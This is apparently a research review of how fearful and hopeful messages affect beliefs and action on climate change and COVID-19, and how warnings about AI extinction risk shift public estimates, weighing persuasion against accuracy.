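Some of Chadwick's advice conflicts with accuracy. To make a good outcome seem possible, Chadwick suggests adding words such as "very", as in "It is very likely that we can make the climate better." The extra word raises the reader's estimate without giving evidence for it. An AI version, "It is very likely that we can keep AI under control", would make a claim that specialists dispute sound settled. A writer could instead give the invented panel's figure, a nineteen in twenty chance of avoiding a major accident, and let readers decide how hopeful to feel.

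### Moving from fear to hope in one message

If fear comes from the danger and hope from the remedy, as Nabi and Myrick argue, a writer could frighten people first and then show them a way out. Nabi calls a planned sequence of emotions "emotional flow". *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that the shift is supposed to hold people's attention and make the message more persuasive. It cites a study in which moving from fear to reassurance persuaded people more than fear alone. But in its own results, students' existing views of the vaccine predicted their intentions better than emotional flow did.

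Nabi and Myrick tested their idea on two existing datasets about sun safety messages. In both, the link between hope and people's intentions depended on how capable they felt of protecting themselves. The result held after the researchers controlled for severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy, so hope seemed to add something to the usual components of a fear appeal. Han, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Hope mingled with fear*, found a similar pattern in three online experiments with 429, 762 and 1,669 people who read news texts about climate change. People who perceived more threat or more efficacy had stronger intentions to act, and both fear and hope helped to explain these links. Both teams studied intentions rather than behaviour.

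In *Can you picture it?*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) tested a message that moves from a dark future to a bright one. They randomly assigned 382 American adults to read one of four blog posts. One described a dark future in 2040, with more flooding and disease. Another described a bright future in which people had come together to deal with climate change. The third joined the two texts, dark part first, and the control post was about handwashing. The table gives the average scores on scales from 1 to 7.

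| Blog post | Fear | Hope | Arguing against the post | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark future | 3.88 | 2.52 | 3.09 | 4.20 |
| Bright future | 2.07 | 3.99 | 3.57 | 3.78 |
| Dark, then bright | 3.21 | 3.09 | 3.54 | 3.68 |
| Handwashing | 1.63 | 3.55 | 2.86 | 3.65 |

The combined post frightened people but left them no more hopeful than the post about handwashing did. The bright post left people only 0.44 points more hopeful than the handwashing post, a difference that could be due to chance. Both posts that described a bright future provoked more disagreement than the handwashing post. In that future, burning fossil fuels was illegal and animals had legal protections, which some people who take climate change seriously would dislike. Readers who doubted that government could act well argued against it most.

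None of the posts raised intentions significantly, although the dark one came closest. But with about 95 people per post, the experiment would probably have missed an effect of d = 0.2.

It is also uncertain where in a message the hopeful part should go. Reynolds (2020), in *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic*, reports on research by Brandi Morris and colleagues, in which appeals with pessimistic endings engaged people more than appeals with optimistic ones. According to Faunalytics' *Impact Of Affective Endings Of Climate Change Appeals*, Morris's team had expected this because they thought a pessimistic ending would keep people aroused, which would make the risk seem greater and individual action more worthwhile. If they are right, a hopeful ending may undo some of the effect of the frightening part.

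### Hope that leads to action and hope that reassures

Some climate campaigners call false comfort "hopium", a blend of hope and opium. In *Hopium or empowering hope?*, Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023) combined 46 studies to find out whether hopeful people engage more or less with climate change. They counted actions, intentions, support for policy and the wish to learn more as engagement. In the 39 studies that measured this link, the average correlation was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in hope account for only about 3% of the differences in engagement.

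The average combines studies of different kinds of hope, and their results differed sharply. Hope about taking action, alone or with others, had a correlation of 0.40. Hope based on the belief that climate change was not a serious problem, or would solve itself, had a correlation of −0.40. Hope about climate change in general, which could mean either, had a correlation of only 0.13. Simply asking "How hopeful are you?" therefore groups people who are ready to act with people who see no need to.

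These figures can't show that hope causes action. All the purely correlational studies measured hope and engagement at the same time, so people may have become hopeful because they were already campaigning. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim also cite work in which the link between hope and engagement disappeared or reversed after researchers controlled for efficacy. Believing that action works may make people both hopeful and more likely to act, without the hope itself leading to action.

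Geiger, Dwyer and Swim call the reassuring kind of hope "denial hope". The name is fair when the subject is climate change, because scientists agree that climate change is real and serious. For AI, it would assume that the danger is serious, which is in dispute. A person who feels hopeful because extinction seems very unlikely might be refusing to face the danger, or might agree with the many AI researchers who put the risk near zero.

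### What happens when experimenters raise hope

Geiger, Dwyer and Swim also combined 24 studies in which researchers tried to increase hope with 33 different messages or activities. These raised engagement by d = 0.08, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 0.17. At that size, about 53% of the people who saw a hopeful message would score above the comparison group's average.

Twelve of the 33 were meant to show that society could deal with climate change, for instance by describing solar panels or recent policies. This is probably what most writers mean by a hopeful message, and its effect was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Two messages about what the reader could personally contribute had a somewhat larger effect, 0.18, but chance could explain that as well. One of them said that a government agency was likely to take citizens' comments into account. The largest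 effect, 0.49, came from a training programme and a computer simulation, which took much longer than reading a text. Neither study had a control group, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

The messages raised hope by only 0.31 on average, which may explain these weak results. But if hope were the cause of engagement, messages that raised hope more should also have raised engagement more, and they did not once the researchers excluded one study with unusually large effects on both. The successful messages may have worked by making people feel capable, with hope as a by-product.

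Geiger, Dwyer and Swim left beliefs about climate change out of their analysis, so it doesn't show whether hopeful messages make people's judgements more accurate. Bilandzic, Kalch and Soentgen measured perceived threat in *Effects of goal framing and emotions on perceived threat* (2017). A message about the good results of protecting the climate increased hope, which in turn lowered both perceived threat and willingness to make sacrifices. Messages about the harm of doing nothing increased both, through guilt and fear.

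This differs from Lu and colleagues' finding that hope as a lasting tendency had no detectable link with expectations about bad events. A hope appeal may lower people's estimate of a danger when the hope concerns that same danger. If so, a message about how well AI could turn out might lower readers' estimates of the risk of an AI accident. Whether this made their estimates more accurate would depend on how high they were to begin with.

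### A frightening text in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a megastudy, one large experiment that tests many messages against the same control group. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Afterwards they measured four outcomes:

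- **Belief**, the average rating from 0 to 100 of four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency".
- **Policy support**, the average agreement from 0 to 100 with nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes.
- **Sharing**, whether people were willing to post a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy.
- **Tree planting**, a tedious task in which people searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. The researchers paid for one real tree per completed page, up to eight.

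One of the interventions imitated the "doom and gloom" style of much climate writing. People rated their emotions about climate change before and after reading a text with images about its consequences. The text said climate change was happening faster than scientists had expected, and told anyone who was worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". In describing the text, the researchers mention consequences but no recommended action. It was therefore closer to pure threat than to a full fear appeal, and Witte's model predicts that such a text will lead many people to control their fear instead of the danger.

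People who read the text were 12.1% more willing to share the tip than the control group, the largest gain of the eleven interventions. Their average belief and policy support did not detectably change, and they planted fewer trees. A researcher could therefore have judged the text the best intervention or a harmful one, depending on whether they measured only sharing or only tree planting.

The response also depended on what people already believed. Among those whose initial belief was below about 65 out of 100, the text reduced support for climate policy, which the overall average hid. But reading the text made sceptics more willing to share the tip. The results for sceptics are less secure than the overall averages because the researchers did not ask people about their beliefs beforehand, and instead estimated them from answers given after the intervention.

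Tree planting may have fallen for at least two reasons. The interventions that reduced it also took the longest, so people may have had less time or patience left for a dull task. But some interventions still reduced tree planting after the researchers adjusted for time. The researchers also suggest that a vivid account of the danger may have made planting a few trees seem pointless.

The nearest thing to a hope appeal in the trial was a text about successful collective action. It described the recovery of the ozone layer and local protests that had changed policy, and told people that there was still time to make a difference. It increased support for climate policy, and it strengthened belief most among people who were unsure. Neither it nor any of the other ten interventions increased tree planting. The largest gains in the trial were modest. A task that brought the effects of climate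 change closer to home raised belief by 2.3 points, and writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult in about 2055 raised policy support by 2.6 points.

*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* analysed the responses of the 5,167 people who read the frightening text. Afterwards, they felt more anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt, and less hope and indifference. Those whose negative emotions rose more had higher scores on all climate-friendly outcomes. Hope and indifference together predicted weaker belief and less action, mainly because of indifference. The paper concludes that communicators should try to reduce indifference to the climate crisis.

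This result can be true even though the frightened group in the trial planted fewer trees than the control group. Researchers assigned the text at random, but they did not assign how upset each reader became. People who already cared about the climate probably became more upset and would have planted more trees anyway. The comparison with the control group is therefore the better guide to the effect of frightening people.

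### Attitudes move a little, donations do not

Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested whether the best-known techniques persuade people. In a registered report, a journal accepts the design of a study before anyone knows the results, so disappointing findings can't prevent publication. The team first repeated experiments on three highly cited techniques with 3,216 people and found little evidence that the techniques were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited techniques on 13,544 Americans. Six changed more than one attitude, by one to four percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

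The effects hardly differed between supporters of different parties. The results did not support several theories which predict that messages work best on the audience they are designed for. The researchers also could not establish why the successful messages worked, because the strongest ones changed several states of mind at once.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit for emotional storytelling. In this experiment, 1,654 American parents read about two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one with weak ones. Some read a factual report. Others read the same content as an AI-written letter, presented as coming from a stranger living in that year or from their own child grown up. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but did not detectably increase support for a package of climate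 policies. The shares of parents who donated a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity were three and four percentage points higher in the letter groups than in the factual group, which is within the range of chance.

The letters did change one judgement about probability. Parents who read the letters rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, although both groups had received the same information. The researchers had not planned a firm test of this, and they analysed only the parents who had opened both futures. That left 659 people in the factual group but 515 and 480 in the two letter groups, so the groups may no longer have been alike. If the result holds up, a vivid account of a good future can make people less optimistic, perhaps because it seems too good to be true.

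Frightening messages can work better among people who already support the cause, at least for actions that take little effort. SciCommBites' *Climate Doom Sometimes Works* describes a study of emails from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, in which a negative tone increased engagement. Everyone who received the emails had subscribed to them, so the result probably doesn't apply to people who doubt that there is a problem.

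### Whether emotion beats facts

In September 2026 the University of Geneva announced a meta-analysis by Tobias Brosch and Mario Herberz of 71 studies with 216,000 participants. They compared 15 ways of communicating about climate change, from explaining the science to describing health or financial consequences. According to Sustainability Online's *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action*, nearly all the approaches had a positive effect on intentions, behaviour or support for policy. Emotional stories, appeals to wonder at nature, and moral or religious arguments were among the stronger ones. Messages that stressed responsibility, such as "success depends largely on you", had little or no effect and may have provoked resistance.

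Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study* summed this up with a headline that could mislead someone choosing between fear and hope. Wonder is neither fear nor hope, and a good result for emotional stories as a group doesn't show whether frightening or encouraging ones work better. Messages that use different strategies also tend to differ in content. When Powdthavee and colleagues kept the content the same and changed only how it was told, the emotional versions did no better than the facts. Brosch also pointed out that most of the studies measured the effect of a single exposure and that repetition can strengthen a message.

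The poor result for responsibility messages is compatible with the promising one for personal efficacy in Geiger, Dwyer and Swim's analysis, because the two kinds of message differ. An efficacy message, such as telling people that an agency reads their comments, gives them a reason to think that writing would help. A responsibility message tells people that success depends on them, which is a burden and, for a problem as large as climate change, plainly untrue.

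Facts have a clearer advantage when the aim is accuracy. Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024), in a 27-country study of messages about the scientific consensus, cite two meta-analyses which found that telling people how many climate scientists agree substantially corrects their misperceptions. One estimated the effect at 0.56, several times the average effect of induced hope on engagement. The comparison slightly favours facts, since repeating a percentage one has just read is easier than changing one's habits. But this is one of the few effects in climate research that concern accuracy, which researchers can measure here because they know the right answer, about 97%.

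### What carries over to AI

The gap between easy responses and those that take effort will probably carry over to messages about AI. It appeared in both megastudies, and Leventhal and colleagues found it with tetanus injections, a very different subject from climate change. Frightening messages about AI will therefore probably prompt more posts than letters to representatives. Frightened readers' willingness to share a message also does not depend on its accuracy, so alarming claims about AI may spread further than careful ones.

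The small effects on belief may not carry over to messages about AI. In the 63-country trial, average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise, and several interventions worked best on people who were unsure. Far fewer people have a settled view on whether AI could escape human control. In the Existential Risk Observatory's summer 2026 survey, about a third of participants named AI among the possible causes of extinction. Messages about AI could therefore change beliefs by much more than two points, and a misleading message could do correspondingly more damage.

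Scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, so in climate research stronger belief is usually more accurate belief, and a message about the consensus both informs and persuades. AI researchers disagree too widely about extinction from AI for an honest writer to produce an equivalent message. The nearest equivalent is a message that reports their disagreement, which would not necessarily increase concern, and a rise in concern would not necessarily be an improvement.

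The intervention that strengthened belief most gave people examples of recent disasters in their own region, such as the hurricanes of 2017 for Americans. A writer can do the same for fraud that uses AI or for jobs lost to automation, but not for human extinction, which has no precedent. The slowness of climate change also matters, because the letter to a child in 2055 relies on the idea that small efforts add up over decades. That idea would make less sense to anyone who expects the decisive events within a few years.

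The worse response among sceptics is the hardest result to apply to AI. People who reject climate science may have heard the frightening case many times and have replies ready, and climate change divides the parties in the United States. AI sceptics have had less practice at answering such arguments. But Voelkel and colleagues found that party made little difference to how well messages worked, so the bad reaction may come from disbelief rather than politics. In that case it would appear with AI too, and a frightening text might make people who see little risk less willing to support a testing law.

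An experimenter can check for this by measuring beliefs beforehand and reporting results for sceptics separately. It would also help to ask about the two kinds of hope separately, with one question on whether laws or research could make AI safer and another on whether the warnings are exaggerated. The answers would show whether a hopeful message had changed beliefs about the remedy or about the danger.

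Experience in persuasion is a poor substitute for such a test. Vlasceanu and colleagues report a linked study in which behavioural scientists and members of the public predicted how the interventions would affect Americans. The scientists predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting.

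## Checking alarm against the facts: evidence from the pandemic

COVID-19 is the best available test of whether alarmed people judge a danger accurately. Like the dangers people fear from AI, it was new and frightening, but its cases and deaths were counted daily. Researchers could ask people how likely an infected person was to die and compare the answers with a measured rate, which they can't do for human extinction.

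### Too few infections, too many deaths per infection

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compares forecasts that 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public made in April 2020 with what had happened by the end of the year. The researchers found the experts, who included epidemiologists, statisticians and doctors, through social media. The table shows the median answers.

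| UK, by 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections | About 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected people | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 |

The public's median answer was about 25 times too low for infections and more than three times too high for the death rate among infected people. A message that simply made people more alarmed would probably have raised all three forecasts, making the one for the death rate less accurate and the other two more accurate.

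The experts came closer on every question, but they still forecast fewer than half of the deaths. For each of four questions, participants also gave a range that they were 75% sure would contain the answer. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average, but the experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the public's 0.5. Experts don't always forecast too low, however. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak in which four of the seven "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred. A writer therefore can't correct an expert warning by assuming that such warnings are usually too mild or too alarming.

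People overestimated the severity of the disease long after good figures were available. Brookings' *How misinformation is distorting COVID policies and behaviors* reports a December 2020 survey in which American adults estimated what percentage of infected people had needed hospital care. The right answer was very probably between 1% and 5%. Only 18% answered in that range, and 35% said at least half, a rate that would have overwhelmed hospitals throughout the pandemic. *The new normal*, which used five samples from 2021 and 2022, found a median answer of 30% to a similar question.

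Ladapo, Rothwell and Ramirez (2021), in *Association of COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions With Household Isolation in the United States*, used data from the same series of Gallup surveys. People under 55 accounted for 7% of American COVID deaths in the summer of 2020, but respondents put their share at 43%. Fear may not explain all of that gap. The survey asked people to divide the deaths among six age groups, four of them under 55, so someone who guessed by splitting them equally would have answered 67%. Other researchers found that people who overestimated how many Americans have red hair were also more pessimistic about COVID, so some people may overestimate anything rare, whether or not it frightens them.

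*Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior* (2020) found the opposite error, with 67% of respondents in seven US states putting the death rate below the measured rate for their own county. Much of the conflict probably comes from the benchmark, which was the case fatality rate, or deaths divided by confirmed cases. Suppose that 10,000 people catch a virus, 2,000 test positive and 100 die. The case fatality rate is 5%, but only 1% of infected people have died. Someone who answers 3% has underestimated the first rate and overestimated the second. So even with daily statistics, researchers could disagree about whether the public was too frightened or not frightened enough.

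### Who got which facts wrong

For *Socially Optimal Mistakes?*, Abel, Byker and Carpenter (2020) asked 928 Americans in March 2020 how many out of 1,000 infected people in each age group would die. The average answer was too high for every group up to age 70, and about ten times too high for the youngest. The median answer for people over 70 was less than half the true rate. Respondents assumed that the risk rose by a similar amount with each decade of age, but it actually multiplied. In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2022) likewise found that older Americans underestimated their own risk and younger ones overestimated theirs.

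*Use of Rapid Online Surveys to Assess People's Perceptions During Infectious Disease Outbreaks* reports an early 2020 survey in which 96% of Americans knew that older adults were among the likeliest to die, but 54% also thought that children were at high risk. Respondents could rank the risks correctly but greatly underestimated the differences between them. A general warning would have helped older people but misled younger ones.

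Brookings concludes that Republicans consistently underestimated the risks and Democrats consistently overestimated them, but its figures show both kinds of error in both parties. Democrats were further off about the danger to young people, and 41% of them greatly overestimated how many infected people needed hospital care, putting it at half or more. But 28% of Republicans did the same. Republicans did worse when they compared COVID with other causes of death. In September 2020, 41% of them said that flu had killed more people than COVID that year, compared with 13% of Democrats. A respondent's party alone was therefore not enough to tell whether that person needed to hear that COVID was more dangerous or less.

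Accuracy also varied with people's news habits. Brookings found that people who got their news mainly from social media had the least accurate idea of how risk varied with age. In Abel and colleagues' sample, people who followed left-leaning media or lived in areas with more COVID victims were more likely to overestimate the risk. These are correlations, and people choose their news partly to suit what they already believe.

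### Whether worry went with accuracy

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people in Britain worried more about COVID than about any other subject on the researchers' list. The correlation between how much danger each person felt and their actual risk, estimated from age and health, was only 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. This counts against the idea, suggested by affective intelligence theory, that fear makes people learn, since the most worried public in decades should then have been well informed.

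Skill with numbers was a better sign of accuracy. Among Americans who answered two test questions on probability correctly, 34% gave the right range for hospital care, nearly twice the share of all adults, though a large gap between the parties remained. Abel and colleagues tested the role of careful thought by giving some people an extra mental task while they estimated the risk, and this raised their estimates. The researchers attribute the increase to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

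*Coronavirus Perceptions And Economic Anxiety* (2020) found that people on average thought the virus was much deadlier and more contagious than official estimates indicated, and that those with higher estimates were more anxious about the economy. The survey can't show whether the estimates caused the anxiety.

### When a danger seems unavoidable

Fatalism is the belief that one's actions make little difference to important outcomes. A frightening message can cause it by raising people's estimate of the danger too far, even if the message never mentions whether precautions work.

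*Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19* (Akesson, 2020) describes an experiment that tested this in late March 2020 by randomly showing people either a high or a low estimate of how many others one infected person would infect. Participants had overestimated how infectious the virus was. Those who believed it was more infectious were less willing to take preventive measures, according to *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support for the zero-COVID policy*. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey, provided the estimates affected willingness only through beliefs about infectiousness. The team registered the trial a month after it ended, so the registration can't confirm that they planned the analysis in advance.

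A simple calculation shows why giving up can follow logically from an exaggerated belief. Suppose someone will have 20 risky contacts, each with a chance r of infection, and a mask would halve r. The mask then lowers the total chance of infection by

(1 − r/2)²⁰ − (1 − r)²⁰

If r is 2%, the mask cuts the chance of infection from 33% to 18%. If r is 5%, it cuts the chance from 64% to 40%, so a moderate rise in the estimate makes the mask more worthwhile. But if r is 30%, the mask cuts the chance only from nearly 100% to 96%, and many people would not bother. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost certain whatever governments do has the same reason to ignore a proposed testing law.

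Not every overestimate discouraged people. Ladapo and colleagues found that people who overestimated the danger were more likely to avoid contact outside their household, by 6 to 12 percentage points depending on the question. They asked about severity, whereas Akesson's questions were about how easily the virus spread. People have more reason to avoid a disease if it is severe, but less if everyone will catch it anyway. The Ladapo result comes from surveys, so isolating may also have led people to believe that the virus was very dangerous.

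Hayes and Clerk used arguments instead of numbers to change how fatalistic Americans were. According to *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal in Times of the Coronavirus Pandemic*, a message that called the pandemic unstoppable and said that efforts to slow it might do more harm than good made people more fatalistic. A hopeful message about effective action and people pulling together made them less so. In the paper's own surveys, more fearful people were more fatalistic in Switzerland but not in Israel. The Hayes and Clerk messages differed in content as well as tone, so the hopeful one may have worked because it gave people reasons to think that precautions helped.

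### Correct figures, and the figures left out

Abel and colleagues also told some participants the death rate for their own age group, which was usually lower than they had thought. This did not change donations to a COVID emergency fund, but it made participants nine percentage points less likely to watch a video on protecting old people. When the researchers added the death rate for older people, that drop disappeared, and participants were almost seven points more likely to donate than the control group. The first message was true, but it corrected only people's overestimate of their own risk, which had made them too cautious.

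In a later experiment, most participants lowered their estimate of the risk after seeing the correct figure but still put it too high, even though they called the information relevant and credible. Many had described the risk as "low" while overestimating it about tenfold, and then reported that the true figure was not much different from what they had thought. Similarly, a reader who put an AI risk at 10% and was then told it was 1% might feel that both numbers meant "low".

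Selecting among true facts can move opinion as much as emotional wording. In an experiment reported by Brookings, researchers randomly assigned people to read accurate news items of about 44 words on average, some alarming and others reassuring. Support for reopening schools ranged from 43% to 60% among Joe Biden's voters and from 64% to 80% among Donald Trump's, depending on the item. If Biden's voters saw only the most alarming item and Trump's only the most reassuring one, the gap would be 37 points, and the opposite arrangement would cut it to four. The experiment did not test whether the items made people's beliefs about the virus more accurate.

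People may learn more from figures when they also picture what the figures mean. In MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, 300 Americans judged the local risk of 15 everyday activities, such as shopping for groceries, and their answers did not match local statistics. The lab reports that an imagination exercise helped people judge the real risks more accurately. Vividness may therefore distort or improve an estimate, depending on whether it comes with a correct figure.

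### Losses and gains in 84 countries

*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test of frightening wording about COVID. All 15,929 participants received the same four recommendations, such as wearing a mask and staying at home. Half read that by following the steps "you can protect yourself and others". The other half read that if they did not, "you can endanger yourself and others". Two other wordings of each message produced similar results.

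The loss version made people more anxious than the gain version did (an average of 2.58 against 2.30 on a five-point scale, d = 0.25). Its effect on intentions was only 0.03, and its effects on support for government measures were just as small. The pattern was consistent across the countries.

Greater anxiety also did not lead more people to seek information about COVID. When participants were offered more information, about 75% said yes. The share was 1.2 points lower in the loss group, a difference that chance could explain. Across many defensible versions of the analysis, most showed a small but statistically significant drop, always under four points.

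The experiment has three important limits. No participants read a message without a gain or loss frame, so the experiment can't show whether the loss version raised anxiety or the gain version reduced it. Intentions were already at 6.47 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. Participants also did not estimate their risk, so the experiment can't show whether the more anxious group judged it more or less accurately.

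A smaller study by Gantiva, Jiménez-Leal and Urriago-Rayo (2021), in *Framing Messages to Deal With the COVID-19 Crisis*, suggests that gain and loss frames affect different things. Its 319 participants judged that gain messages about health would do most to strengthen their intentions, and that loss messages would do most to make the risk seem greater. However, these were predictions about which messages would work, and people often predict persuasion badly. *Persuasiveness of Public Health Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes the wider evidence on the two frames as mixed.

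### Exaggeration, reassurance and trust

Some overestimates may have been useful. Young people who thought they were in great danger probably took more care and infected fewer others, and Abel and colleagues ask whether correcting them would be wise. *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology* describes a model by Pestow in which greater perceived risk reduces infections but does not clearly make society better off, because constant caution is a burden too. Pestow also argues that governments that manipulate people's sense of risk undermine democracy. Abel and colleagues' own experiment weakens the case for leaving errors uncorrected, since giving people both true figures did not reduce their concern for others.

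Exaggeration may also make people stop believing warnings. In a 2021 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, 57% of unvaccinated American adults said the news had generally exaggerated the seriousness of the pandemic, while about three quarters of vaccinated adults said the news had been correct or had understated it. In an ABC News poll that year, 35% of Americans and 57% of Republicans thought the government was exaggerating the risk of the Delta variant.

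These polls do not show that overstated warnings destroyed trust. People who already distrusted the government may have dismissed accurate warnings as exaggerated. Some people may have correctly thought that the news overstated the danger to children, but then wrongly concluded that an unvaccinated 70-year-old was safe. To test how overstated warnings affect trust, an experiment would have to randomly give people an accurate or an inflated forecast, let them see the outcome, and then measure whether they believed the next warning.

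Honestly revising a warning can also reduce trust. Pew Research Center's *Unvaccinated Americans are at higher risk from COVID-19 but express less concern* reports that most unvaccinated people reacted negatively to changes in health guidance. Giving a range and explaining what would change it may prepare readers for a revision, but these polls did not test that.

The evidence on false reassurance is more direct. Brookings notes that among Republicans who watched Fox News, social distancing differed between viewers of Tucker Carlson, who warned about the virus, and viewers of Sean Hannity, who dismissed it. Abel and colleagues cite research by Bursztyn and co-authors which found that misconceptions spread by the media led to more cases and deaths. Playing down a real danger can therefore do measurable harm within weeks, whereas any loss of trust from overstating one is slower and harder to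 trace.

### Why a virus is an easier case than AI

During the pandemic, people could check a warning against the next day's figures and what was happening to their neighbours, yet many still misjudged the danger by a factor of ten. People estimating the risk of extinction from AI have no such feedback, so their errors could be larger and last longer. People could also wear a mask without anyone else's help, whereas the remedies for AI risk depend on others, which probably makes fatalism more likely.

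The framing result may transfer least well, because people had already been hearing about COVID for months when Dorison and colleagues ran their experiment. The researchers suggest testing frames on newer issues, and loss of control over AI is newer to much of the public.

People also responded more to what was happening than to what experts predicted. In *Cognitive Dissonance in the Use of Scientific Estimates*, Peralta and Scott (2021) studied how Americans reacted when the leading model of COVID deaths changed its projections. Americans' precautions mostly followed current outcomes, and they relied on the projections more when these were optimistic. Warnings about extinction from AI can only be pessimistic forecasts, the kind that people used least during the pandemic.

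## What AI risk messages have done to beliefs about AI

Since 2023 researchers have shown people warnings about AI, and nearly all have measured whether people's estimates or ratings went up or down afterwards. Researchers could check beliefs about COVID against outcomes, but nobody could do this for estimates of extinction risk, so any judgement about their accuracy has to rest on benchmarks and on the pattern of the changes.

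### Estimates before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory ran the earliest trial. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) tested news articles and videos in ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video, and answered again. The average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. Georgiadis counted any rise as an increase in awareness, whether it was from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. The rise moved the average further from the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% but closer to the median AI safety leader's 25%, though neither group answered exactly this question.

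The trial had no control group, so two other things could explain part of the rise. Participants may have guessed what the researcher hoped to see and answered accordingly (a demand effect), and people don't reliably give the same number when asked the same question twice.

AI Impacts, which also surveyed AI researchers, polled about 570 Americans for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. As a placebo, one of the arguments was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. People rated the music argument the third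 most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for being compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

In the first, small round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Estimates rose overall in the rounds without counterarguments. The comparison is only suggestive, because AI Impacts ran the rounds one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. But it fits the worry that people's estimates after a one-sided warning reflect little more than which side they heard.

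The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter on the post pointed out the likely reason. The text mentions an expert estimate of about 5%, while participants started from a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so most of them had good reason to lower their estimates. Although the argument failed as a warning, it probably brought participants closer to what AI researchers think.

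A much longer warning produced a rise about as large as the one Georgiadis found. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the idea that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

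That figure overstates the change. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, whose midpoints are 50% and 70%. A median can move a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Attendees also became surer of their answers, with the share who were "very" or "completely" confident rising from 17% to 28%. People whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and not just becoming confused. However, people misled by a one-sided argument will also feel surer, so a rise in confidence is evidence of accuracy only if it is larger among people who turn out to be right.

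The most interesting result concerns how much people already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly how people should learn, because an argument they have already heard is not new evidence. But those who knew the arguments well did not arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers, which we would expect if hearing the arguments raised estimates permanently. The effect may wear off, newcomers who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may already be unusually worried, or the mood in the room may have caused part of the rise in their estimates.

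The surveys can't establish how much the talk persuaded its audience. About 180 people attended, but only 89 completed both surveys, and another 40 completed only the first. If sceptics were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, those 89 would look more persuaded than the whole audience was. The speaker was also a co-author of the study.

The attendees' estimates started far above the median of any panel of specialists, so by those benchmarks the evening made them less accurate. The comparison is not quite fair, because people answered the Harvard question on the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone could reasonably give 50% on that assumption and a much lower figure without it.

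### Fear, hope and whether readers believe the message

Unlike these trials, a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford compared one emotion with another. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

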